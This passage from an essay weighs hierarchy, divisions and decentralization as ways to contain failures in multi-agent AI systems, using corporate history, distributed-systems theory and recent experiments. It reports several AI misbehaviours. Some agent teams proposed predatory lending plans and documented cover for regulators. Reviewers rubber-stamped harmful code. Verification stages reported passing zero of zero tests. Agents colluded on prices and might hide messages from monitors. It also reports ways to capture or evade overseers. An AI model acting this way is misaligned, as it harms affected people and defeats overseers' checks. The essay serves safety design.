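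Each division would need its own credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open files and services). The keys for the payroll product should not open the code for the booking product. If they do, only an instruction separates the two divisions, and a misaligned or misled agent can ignore it. Each division would also need its own working data and a fixed allowance of money and computing power, and it should stop and ask for more when the allowance runs out. If divisions can draw on a common pool instead, one stuck in a loop can halt the other nine. Overloaded machines similarly halted many of Anthropic's runs when about 100 agents shared a machine.

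The divisions should exchange only what their work requires, in a form that is easy to check. For example, the booking team might receive finished, numbered versions of the payroll software without access to the payroll agents' notes or drafts. An agent can hardly make a persuasive but false argument in a message that can contain only a version number and a test result. The test result could still be false, so the receiving team should rerun the most important tests.

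The central office would set the budgets, run its own tests on finished work and be able to suspend a division. It would not assign tasks or edit code. This keeps its workload manageable, and capturing the central office would not by itself let an attacker rewrite ten products.

The plan costs more than a functional one. The firm pays for ten sets of testers, and ten teams may each write their own login page. If those pages share a security hole, all ten divisions have to fix it. The U-form avoids this duplication through specialization. The plan also exposes the firm to General Motors' problem of 1920, because ten divisions that run on one model may all make the same bad decision in the same week. And agents sometimes find connections between divisions that the designers did not know about.

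### A system of 101 agents

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much divisions might help. Suppose one worker in a system of 101 agents produces something harmful, such as a corrupted piece of code. The worker gets one attempt, and each checkpoint independently has a 30% chance of wrongly passing the output. Once a checkpoint passes the output, the agent that checked it and every agent beyond it use the output and count as affected.

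With one centre and 100 workers, a bad worker's output has a 30% chance of reaching the centre and the other 99 workers. The average number of agents affected, including the bad worker, is 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31.

If the 100 workers are instead split into ten divisions of ten, each with one member acting as lead, the output has a 30% chance of getting past the lead and reaching the nine other members. To go further it must also get past the central office, and the chance of passing both checkpoints is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. There are 91 agents outside the division, counting the central office, so the average is 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.09 × 91, or about 12.

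Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With a single centre, a bad output affects nobody else 70% of the time and everybody 30% of the time. With divisions, it affects nobody else 70% of the time, one division 21% of the time and everybody 9% of the time. Divisions therefore contain most of the failures that would otherwise reach everybody, although they don't stop more of the bad output at the start.

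The result also depends on which agent is bad:

| Bad component | Affected with one centre | Affected with ten divisions |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 31 | 12 |
| A division's lead | (none exist) | 37 |
| The centre, if the others obey it | 101 | 101 |
| An agent picked at random | 32 | 15 |

A bad lead does more damage than an ordinary worker would under a single centre, because it affects its own division without passing any check and then has a 30% chance of reaching everyone else. The plan creates ten leads. It still does less damage on average than a single centre if every agent is equally likely to go bad, but an attacker would target the leads.

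Divisions don't help against a bad central office that can give orders. If the leads checked its orders and each wrongly accepted a harmful one 30% of the time, the average number of agents affected would fall from 101 to 31, but workers under a single centre could make the same check with the same result. Removing the central office's power to assign tasks does more, because a bad one could then no longer order harmful work, although it could still cut off all ten budgets. It could also approve everything submitted to it, which would raise the average number of agents affected by a bad worker from 12 to 31.

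The figure is also 31 if the lead and the central office always make the same mistakes, which is a real danger when both run on the same model. The advantage also shrinks when the checks are less reliable. If each checkpoint lets through half of the bad output, the averages are 51 with a single centre and 28 with divisions.

A defender of central hierarchy can fairly reply that two independent checkers at the single centre would lower the average to 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 10, slightly better than the divisional result of 12. Most of the improvement from 31 to 12 comes from the additional check, which does not require divisions.

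The calculation so far has assumed that every agent uses everything that gets through, but a self-contained division is designed so that most of its work never needs to leave. If only one in ten of its outputs is useful to the other divisions, the average falls to 1 + 2.7 + 0.8, or about 4.5. Outputs that stay inside also need only one check. A single centre could get a similar benefit by sending each result only to the few workers who need it, but it would then have something much like divisions. How far this can go depends on the work, since ten separate products are easy to divide but a proof whose every step relies on earlier ones may not be.

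### Barings and AIG

A single unit can ruin a company with separate subsidiaries. Barings, a British bank with a history of more than 230 years, collapsed in February 1995 because of unauthorized trading by Nick Leeson, the head of a subsidiary in Singapore. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the subsidiary lost £827 million, or £927 million after the cost of closing its positions. The whole group had about £350 million in capital.

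Leeson was betting on the direction of the markets and putting the losses in secret accounts, while head office believed the business was low-risk and profited from small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. Leeson could do this because he managed both the traders and the staff who recorded and settled the trades. The unit was therefore reporting on its own performance, and its reports showed a profit.

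Head office also kept sending money to the Singapore unit. Just before the collapse, this funding amounted to twice the group's capital, and the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that management had set no limit on it. Internal auditors had pointed out many of the weaknesses in August 1994, but managers acted on their recommendations too slowly or not at all.

Acting promptly would probably have saved the bank. The Independent gives the losses as £21 million in 1993, £185 million in 1994 and £619 million in the first two months of 1995. The group could perhaps have absorbed the losses accumulated by the end of 1994. A firm limit on funding would have forced it to confront them while it could still afford to cover them.

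American International Group (AIG) was a far larger company, with more than $1 trillion in assets. Its unit AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a loan or bond is not repaid. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) reports that the unit contributed just 7% of AIG's net income in 2006. In 2007 it lost $11.5 billion, twice what it had earned in the previous 13 years combined. Only 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts caused these losses. Government assistance to AIG eventually reached $182 billion.

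AIG had a separate financial unit, a structure that the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's had said could help an insurer isolate risk. But AIG guaranteed everything the unit owed. The guarantee let the unit borrow cheaply and attract customers, and as the Congressional Oversight Panel explains, it also made the unit very hard to isolate from its parent. When customers demanded tens of billions of dollars in security for their contracts, they were in effect demanding it from the whole of AIG.

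AIG's central office was weaker than Sloan's at limiting the risks its units took. Lewis (2010), AIG's chief risk officer, testified that the business units were responsible for the risks they took, and that the central risk staff helped them identify and manage those risks. The M-form leaves operating decisions to the units, but letting a unit also decide how much of the company to put at risk removes the main safeguard that General Motors added after 1920.

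AIG's own insurance businesses show how shared assets can expose a division to losses from elsewhere in the company. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that regulators considered these businesses generally sound. But AIG had pooled securities belonging to its American life insurers, lent them out and invested the cash it received in risky mortgage securities. The life insurers therefore faced a possible loss of more than $15 billion from a decision unrelated to life insurance.

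A failure stays in one division if the division can lose only what the centre has given it and cannot falsify the records the centre uses to judge it. A division of agents that can draw on the common budget whenever it runs short has the same unlimited funding that Barings gave Leeson. Letting a lead agent edit its own activity log or choose which tests the auditor runs is like letting Leeson hold both his jobs. The log should go to a store that the division can add to but not change. Unusually good results deserve an audit too. By one internal estimate, Leeson's supposedly low-risk trades had produced more than 60% of the revenue from Barings' derivatives business worldwide.

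A spending limit would not have been enough to restrain AIG's swaps unit, because the contracts cost almost nothing to write. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that AIG sold them without putting up initial collateral, setting aside reserves or hedging (Insurance Journal, 2011). Agents can also do serious damage while spending very little. Deleting a customer database takes one short command, and agreeing to a bad contract takes one email. The central office therefore has to limit what a division may delete, promise or publish as well as what it may spend.

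Even then, the firm that runs the agents is usually responsible for all of them, much as AIG was for its financial unit. If the payroll division leaks customers' bank details, those customers will blame the firm, and the other nine divisions may lose customers and funding even though they made no mistakes.

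## The case for decentralization

Even a small central office is worth attacking. In the plan for ten divisions, whoever captured it could cut off every budget or approve all bad work. Supporters of decentralization would instead have agents, or small groups of them, deal with one another directly under rules that bind them all, with none able to give orders to the rest. Then no single failure or capture could bring down the whole system, and the agents that know most about a problem would decide how to handle it. Independent agents could also catch a bad one without relying on a supervisor that might be bad too.

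The main arguments for decentralization are much older than AI agents. They come from an engineer planning for nuclear war, three computer scientists, an economist, and a group of scholars who studied the government of Los Angeles.

### Networks that survive damage

Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, asked how several hundred communications stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. In a star-shaped network, destroying the hub cuts off every other station. Joining several stars into a larger one helps a little, but a few well-placed strikes still break up the network. Baran called this design "decentralized", although it looks more like Cursor's trees of planners and workers. He preferred a "distributed" network, a grid in which each station connects to several neighbours and no station is special.

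Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted how many survivors could still reach the largest surviving group. No design can save the stations an attack destroys, so the useful measure is how many of the survivors are cut off. With about three times the minimum number of links, even very heavy attacks cut off hardly any, and adding more links helped little. Beyond a certain level of damage, though, the network quickly broke apart.

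For a thousand agents, three times the minimum is about 3,000 links, less than 1% of the number needed for every agent to message every other directly. A decentralized system can therefore be hard to break even when most pairs of agents have no direct link.

Spare links were not enough by themselves. Baran also tried giving each pair of stations three separate fixed routes, but this network lost much of its capacity when its parts were even slightly unreliable, because a fixed route fails if any station along it fails. In the better design, each station chose the next step for a message according to recent traffic, without a central controller. Agents would similarly need the freedom to find a new partner when the usual one stops responding.

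Baran's earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), states that each added part can make a system much more reliable, but only if disruptions to the parts are roughly independent. If a flaw in one model affects a thousand agents at once, their combined reliability is closer to that of a single agent than to that of a thousand independent ones.

A bombed station also goes silent, whereas a misaligned agent keeps sending messages. Baran measured whether the surviving stations could communicate, which doesn't show how well a network would work if some of its agents were lying.

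### Agreement when some agents lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many dishonest members a group can have and still reach agreement. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some are traitors, who may tell different generals different things. The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to the other generals, called lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

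Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant A to attack, and Lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. A cannot tell whether B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because A sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, A has to attack. By the same reasoning, B has to obey an order to retreat, whatever A reports. A treacherous commander can therefore send one loyal lieutenant into battle while the other retreats.

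Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same decision.

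In general, withstanding *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. If 3*f* were enough, three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the parts of *f* generals, because the traitor would control only *f* parts. But three generals cannot withstand one traitor, so 3*f* generals are too few.

Ten agents can withstand three bad ones, and withstanding a fourth would take thirteen. The limit holds however the bad agents behave, even if they conspire. With the original method, ten agents guarding against three bad ones need up to 3,609 messages to agree on what one of them said, though later methods need far fewer.

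Spreading control across more agents reduces risk only if each agent is reliable enough. Suppose each agent independently has a 10% chance of being bad. A system that obeys one orchestrator then has a 10% chance of being under bad control. Four agents that use the generals' method lose their guarantee only if at least two are bad, which happens about 5% of the time. Ten agents lose it only if at least four are bad, which happens about 1.3% of the time. But if each agent has a 40% chance of being bad, ten agents lose the guarantee 62% of the time, so a single orchestrator is safer, with a 40% chance of being bad.

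The limit of 3*f* + 1 applies to unsigned messages, where a lieutenant can misreport what the commander said. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, even three generals can cope with a traitor, because a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" leaves proof of the contradiction. Software agents can sign messages with little computation. But signatures establish only who said what. If ten agents decide by majority vote, five bad ones can still deadlock the vote and six can win it.

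All these results assume that the remaining participants are sound and follow the protocol exactly. Lamport and colleagues considered computers that vote on the result of a calculation, and they point out that voting works only if all the working machines get the same output from the same input. Language models often give different outputs for the same input. Ten sound agents with the same bug report might write ten different repairs, leaving no majority to follow. Voting suits narrow questions, such as whether to release a program or make a payment.

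Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. If ten agents all rely on the forecast in which 10.5K units was misread as 105K, they will agree to order ten times too much material. Lamport and colleagues recommend separate sources for any important input, so some of the agents should read the original chart. A sound agent may also become unreliable during a discussion, since a language model can pick up another agent's bad idea.

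### Decisions where the knowledge is

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of the economy. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a ship is about to sail half empty. A planner can collect statistics, but these lump together things that differ in quality or location, and those differences may matter. Hayek concluded that the planner has to leave decisions that depend on such knowledge to the "man on the spot".

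That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices supplied. If a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin. They do not need to know which of the two happened.

Hayek was writing about using resources well, but his point also applies to containing failures, because a centre that lacks local knowledge can do a lot of damage. For example, an orchestrator might order the deletion of a database because nothing has used it for months. The payroll agent knows that it will need the database for the annual tax forms, but its regular summary to the orchestrator might well have left the database out. The payroll agent can prevent the mistake if it has the authority to refuse the deletion, or at least to delay it until someone has looked into it.

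Prices might also have helped in Anthropic's queue experiment, where agents flooded a system with requests that cost them nothing. A small fee that rose with demand would have signaled to every agent that capacity was scarce and made flooding expensive.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into data that the centre can copy and by letting the centre process much more data. The trend began well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples.

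In their model, a headquarters deals with *N* local managers, who are all alike. It can process information about the operations of *K* of them. Central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone can achieve a share α of the uncoordinated value. Central ownership is then sure to produce more in total if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

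Suppose there are 1,000 managers and α is one half. If headquarters can keep track of only ten of them, central direction has to multiply the value of effort by about 150 before the formula guarantees that centralizing is better. If it can keep track of all 1,000, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

This objection is serious for agent systems because an agent's knowledge of its task is mostly text that it has read or written, and an orchestrator can have a copy. But the orchestrator can read only so much at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the limit for leading models at roughly a million tokens, or fragments of words. If a thousand agents had each gathered 100,000 tokens of notes, an orchestrator with that capacity could read the notes of only ten at once. It could search the rest, but only if it knew what to search for, and the orchestrator in the database example had no reason to ask about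 tax forms.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several arguments in Hayek's defence. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has seen few of them. A distant controller may respond too slowly, which is why rovers on Mars have to act on their own. Nobody can write instructions for every contingency, and the law may require a person on the spot to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves. Their model may even overstate the case for decentralization in agent systems, because its argument for local ownership is that managers put in more effort when they own what they work with, and AI agents presumably don't need that incentive.

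Hayek's argument is therefore likely to get weaker as an argument about efficiency, but that does not make centralizing safe. An orchestrator that has all its workers' information and can direct all of them is far more valuable to capture than one that relies on their judgement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power.

### Many centres under common rules

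Agents in a decentralized system can still work together. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) were responding to reformers who wanted to merge the many local governments of each big American city into one, known as "Gargantua". They called the existing arrangement "polycentric", meaning that it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of each other. It looked chaotic, but they thought it could work as a system if the centres competed, made contracts and had some way to settle disputes. They also said that nobody could judge in advance which of the two arrangements was better.

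Their best example is the Lakewood Plan. When Lakewood became a city in 1954, it bought its public services from Los Angeles County instead of setting up its own departments, and other new cities did the same. A city could buy a police car on continuous patrol, with supporting services, at a set price. It could also buy many services from a neighbouring city or a private firm, or do the work itself.

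Similarly, the firm with ten software products could let each product team buy testing from any of several specialist groups. A bad group would harm only the teams that used it, and those teams would leave once they noticed. The firm would keep specialist testers, which the divisional plan gives up, without relying on a single testing department that could fail every product at once. But the teams would need to be able to tell good testing from bad. Ostrom and colleagues saw the same difficulty in public services, whose value is often hard to measure.

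A polycentric system has more trouble handling harm that crosses boundaries. No city near Los Angeles had much reason to pay for cleaner air while its neighbours kept polluting, so smog control moved to the counties and increasingly to the state. Cities that pumped water from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts.

Water supply also shows how formally independent groups can lose their independence when one of them controls something the others need. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct and required neighbouring areas to join the city to get the water. After strong opposition, a coalition of cities organized the next big supply, from the Colorado River, through a new district. Agents with no boss could lose their independence in the same way if one of them ran the only code repository.

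In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom admitted that the original essay had neglected the general rules that a polycentric system needs. Independent centres can adjust to one another only within rules that somebody enforces. The system is polycentric because no single office has the final say over making, enforcing and changing those rules.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task that people routinely can, in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think AGI may first arise from a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their small-scale example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the report. Testing each agent separately could miss what they can do together.

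They propose putting such agents in a controlled market. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee, because the material makes the database worse for everyone else. Barriers between parts of the market would force risky requests, such as a code-running agent's request for data, through a monitored gateway.

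Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align thoughts they cannot see. They also report that Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one agent that does everything.

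Krier, one of the DeepMind researchers, takes up Drexler's idea in a 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute. Krier quotes Drexler's point that large projects already involve budgets, schedules, audits and "extensive delegation and division of labor". Suppose AI systems help build a chemical plant. One designs it, another estimates the cost and a third checks the design against safety rules, while people approve the spending. A design system with a hidden purpose would have to get its plan past systems that do not share that purpose, and it could not order the materials itself.

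Krier adds that a single model can deceive people without communicating with anyone, while separate agents have to exchange messages to conspire. Engineers can log those messages, limit them or send them through a randomly chosen critic, though Krier concedes that agents may hide messages in innocent-looking text. Engineers can also add a checker or close a channel much faster than they can retrain a model. Krier recommends using different models so that the agents do not all make the same mistakes.

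Agents can also collude without sending one another messages, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did, which weakens the argument about messages. Each seller may have been doing what its owner wanted. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, call this kind of problem "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that pass every individual test still settle into harmful behaviour as a group. Rather than leave the agents to sort things out among themselves, they propose a "governance graph" that sets out who may do what, what the system records and which actions carry penalties.

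### Correcting a network without a head

The resilience that Baran wanted is also a risk, because a network that keeps working after an enemy destroys half its stations will also keep working after its owner switches off half of them. People can at least halt the orchestrator in a hierarchy, but a system of a thousand agents that can all assign work to one another has no orchestrator to halt.

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers, similar to the automatic trading halts on a stock exchange. If transactions between agents suddenly surged, the market could first charge more for each transaction or slow down the busiest agents. If that failed, it could pause everything except essential work until an investigation identified the problem. The triggers would have to be secret and change over time, or agents might learn to stay just below them.

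Halting an agent does not halt the work it has already handed to others. The market would therefore need a reliable record of who delegated what to whom, so that a stop order could reach every agent in the chain. Barriers around the market might allow more time to respond. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that partly separating agent markets from the human economy could help limit the spread of a crisis, although a completely sealed market would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside.

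Correcting agents is harder than halting them when they belong to many different owners. An owner might ignore a repair that costs money or slows its agent down. Tomašev and colleagues would make agents renew their safety certificates periodically, which gives owners a reason to accept repairs. But whoever issues the certificates could then shut any agent out of the market.

They recognize that their market needs some central infrastructure for identities, records and enforcement, and that anyone who took control of it, including a group of agents, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. They call for several independent overseers, and dividing the infrastructure among them would leave an attacker less to gain from capturing any one. A captured overseer that can halt agents but cannot give them tasks is also much less dangerous than a captured orchestrator, though it could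 still do harm by halting only the agents that were about to expose a misbehaving agent.

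## The case that structure matters less than the models

The cases for hierarchy, divisions and decentralization all assume that how agents are organized strongly affects how much harm they do. Some sceptics point to experiments in which replacing the model changed the agents' behaviour far more than rearranging the team did. Others doubt that lessons from companies apply to agents, since agents have no careers to protect, work much faster than people and may be copies of one model.

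### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave both the same 12 tasks, in which serving the client conflicts with treating other people well.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose agents email one another as managers, specialists and interns before a communication director writes a proposal for the client. Each scenario resembles a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, and its data show that many of its most profitable customers are poor or belong to minorities, and keep refinancing or paying late fees. The single agent had to write the same proposal. It received a list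 of the team's roles and was told to simulate their discussion first, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between its proposal and the team's.

Seven AI models from various companies graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. "Ethics" here meant following Anthropic's constitution, the company's published statement of how its Claude models should behave.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored an average of 2.92 points higher than the team on a 7-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because the single agent refused more often, and refusals earn close to full marks. When both systems did the job, the gap was 2.27 points.

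On the loan task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also planned to document the business reasons in case regulators objected. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, while the team scored 0.35 and 0.8.

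Human raters then judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written each one. They were told to consider what would happen if a company carried out the plan, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the team's 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none was recruited as an ethics expert, but the raters agreed with the AI graders about which system did worse.

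A software team with a project manager and several coders did the other two tasks, and the scores came from running the finished programs. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the teams again did better on the business measure and worse on the ethical one, recommending more misinformation and missing more cases of sepsis.

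### Lost constraints and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues examined the agents' messages and code and found two main reasons for the difference. The first is that splitting up a job can lose a constraint on the whole job. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those responsible for web searches or financial projections did their part without considering who might get hurt. A single agent given the whole problem always considered the ethics explicitly.

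In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying that the program would minimize misinformation. Another agent wrote the formula that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The program put the highest priorities first, so it favoured the articles most likely to be false. Neither agent could see the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the program's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The result looks more like a mix-up than a decision to trade honesty for views, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alignment failures may be capability failures.

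The second reason is that objections had little effect. Consultancy agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing those colleagues, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those willing to help. Other agents saw the problem but added caveats instead of rejecting the plan.

Unlike those objectors, the software team's reviewers had a veto of the kind that Isotopes AI gives its critics, but they often failed to use it. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and checked little else. Shen and colleagues also report that simple review measures did not close the gap.

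A reviewer with a veto therefore needs a clear standard to apply. Someone has to tell the reviewer what constraint the whole job must satisfy and instruct it to test for that constraint, because the coder may never have been told about it.

### Ninety ways to arrange a consultancy

Shen and colleagues tested whether a better arrangement would help by sampling 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents each. The versions were hierarchical, organized around a central hub, flat, or randomly connected. They also varied in their mix of specialists and generalists and in the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics.

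Teams with more well-instructed agents had clearly higher ethics scores and lower business scores. The shape of the team made little difference, although hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both measures. Adding even a few badly instructed agents to a good team made its proposals less ethical without a matching gain in business value.

This is the best evidence that structure matters less than the models, because many of the teams included bad agents and no structure was especially good at containing them. The result counts against the expectation that a hierarchy is safer simply because it is a hierarchy.

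However, the 90 versions differed mainly in who did what and who could email whom. The experiment did not vary the safeguards that supporters of hierarchy and divisions consider most important, such as vetoes, separate credentials and limits on what each unit can spend or delete. The whole team also produced one document, so damage could not stay within one division. Experiments that plant faults in agents' work do find large differences between structures.

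The first comparison is evidence that structure can matter. On the consultancy tasks, replacing one Opus 4.1 agent with a team lowered the ethics score by almost half of the scale. Shen and colleagues found that dividing the work had a large effect, while the choice of organizational chart had a small one.

### A newer model

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers had tested it specifically for safety as an agent. A newer model might improve single agents and teams equally, which would leave the gap unchanged, or it might help teams in particular. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

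score = β₀ + β₁ × team + β₂ × new + β₃ × team × new.

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "new" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The difference between a team and a single agent is then β₁ with the old model and β₁ + β₃ with the new one. The ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, came out as follows:

| Setting | Team's score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
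|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly closed in two settings. In the consultancy, the new model raised the team's ethics score by about 0.50, far more than any choice of structure did. The team's advantage in business value also shrank from 0.55 to 0.06, so there was much less reason to use a team.

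On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by 0.21. A team using the new model scored about 0.07 higher than a single agent using the old one, which supports the view that the model matters more than the structure. But the team still scored 0.14 lower than a single agent using the new model, so dividing the work lowered ethics scores even with a better model.

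Averages also hide rare failures, which matter a great deal for containment. Opus 4.5 teams still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, one about a car plant and one about an election. In the software tasks, ethics scores fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the GPT models showed no clear gap. This is hardly reassuring for GPT-4.1, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. Teams using GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly, so they barely worked as teams. The constitution is also Anthropic's standard, not OpenAI's. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification, they found differences in only some scenarios.

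Newer models have superseded all five of these, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. Later evidence also suggests that the choice of model matters, since models differ in how readily they copy another agent's cheating. But a developer should still test the whole team after each upgrade, because Opus 4.5 removed nearly all of the gap on one software task and none of it on the other.

### Four ways to build one program

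A smaller experiment seems to show that agents work best alone. In *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire (2026), head of engineering at the holiday rental company Wander, compared four arrangements of the same model. According to GEN, a biotechnology news site, a single agent completed all 28 programming tasks, a hierarchy completed 64%, and agents that coordinated through a shared environment completed 32%. A pipeline, in which specialists handled successive stages of the work, completed none.

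Accounts of the experiment differ on what the number 28 refers to. McEntire's *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* also describes 28 tasks, while CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn't work* (2026) describes 28 attempts. But in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, McEntire describes a single job, building a program out of seven connected services, and a scoring rubric fixed in advance, so the 28 were probably points on that rubric. The accounts also differ on whether the pipeline spent its whole $50 budget on planning or only $1.90.

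The strength of this evidence depends on what the score counts. A score of 64% is 18 out of 28, so the hierarchy missed ten and the single agent missed none. If the 28 were independent tasks given to each arrangement, luck alone would put all ten failures on one side less than once in a thousand times. If they were points for one program, a single early mistake could have lost all ten, and a second run might have gone quite differently.

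*When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a larger study of agents that write code, ran each arrangement ten times, and its success rates still have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. If McEntire ran each arrangement once, the experiment shows that these failures can happen but gives little idea of how often.

McEntire says that the hierarchy's coordinator refused to delegate because it judged that dividing the work would be risky. A coordinator that keeps the work to itself is much like a single agent, yet the hierarchy scored 64% and the single agent 100%. The coordinator's instructions might explain the difference, but so might chance.

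The experiment used one model and got results ranging from 0 to 100%, so even at face value it does not show that structure is unimportant. It mainly supports using no more agents than the job needs. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) offers some support for the same advice. On a simulated shopping test, a single agent scored 0.245 and a team 0.185, although a difference that small could easily be chance. The advice may also become more relevant as models improve, if *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is right.

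Some jobs are too large for this advice. Anthropic's 1,000 agents wrote the Fermat proof in little more than a day, and one agent working at the same pace could have needed more than three years. When a job needs a thousand agents, a developer cannot learn how to arrange them from a comparison with one agent.

### Whether agents fail like companies

The other sceptical argument is that the lessons from Du Pont, General Motors and Barings may not apply to AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that management structures were designed around human constraints that agents may not share, and leaves open whether agents need different structures.

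McEntire's experiments offer a partial answer. CIO quotes the paper as saying the agents had "No career incentives. No ego. No politics," but they still behaved like a bad committee. In one pipeline run, reviewers rejected code four times and raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error. All nine stages meant to verify the work reported passing zero out of zero tests.

McEntire gives two explanations for this behaviour. One is that any organization loses information as it passes summaries along. The other is that the models learned bad habits from text written by human organizations. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and the difference matters because developers could train away a bad habit but would have to redesign the system to stop the loss of information.

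*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that any group with a goal has to solve the same basic problems of organizing, whether its members are people or machines. Its evidence comes from an existing classification of failures in 1,642 records of agents at work. The failures fit "almost perfectly" into problems that organization scholars had already identified.

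That classification comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley, which found failures of specification, coordination and verification. The failures Shen and colleagues observed fit this scheme well. The manager left a constraint out of the subtasks, other agents ignored a warning, and reviewers approved work they had not properly checked.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because categories this broad could fit almost any failure of a group. Also, a company and an agent system with the same problem may need different solutions. The INSEAD paper itself concludes that the problems are universal but that researchers still have to discover which solutions suit agents.

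The Berkeley classification also reflects the systems it was drawn from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and keep their own information. Such systems avoid some of the Berkeley failures, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, but they also have failures of their own. The same act can serve one person and fail another. For example, a purchasing agent that hides its employer's maximum price serves its employer but may hinder the supplier's agent. The decentralized markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have many boundaries between agents serving different people, so the Berkeley records are a poor guide to how those markets would fail.

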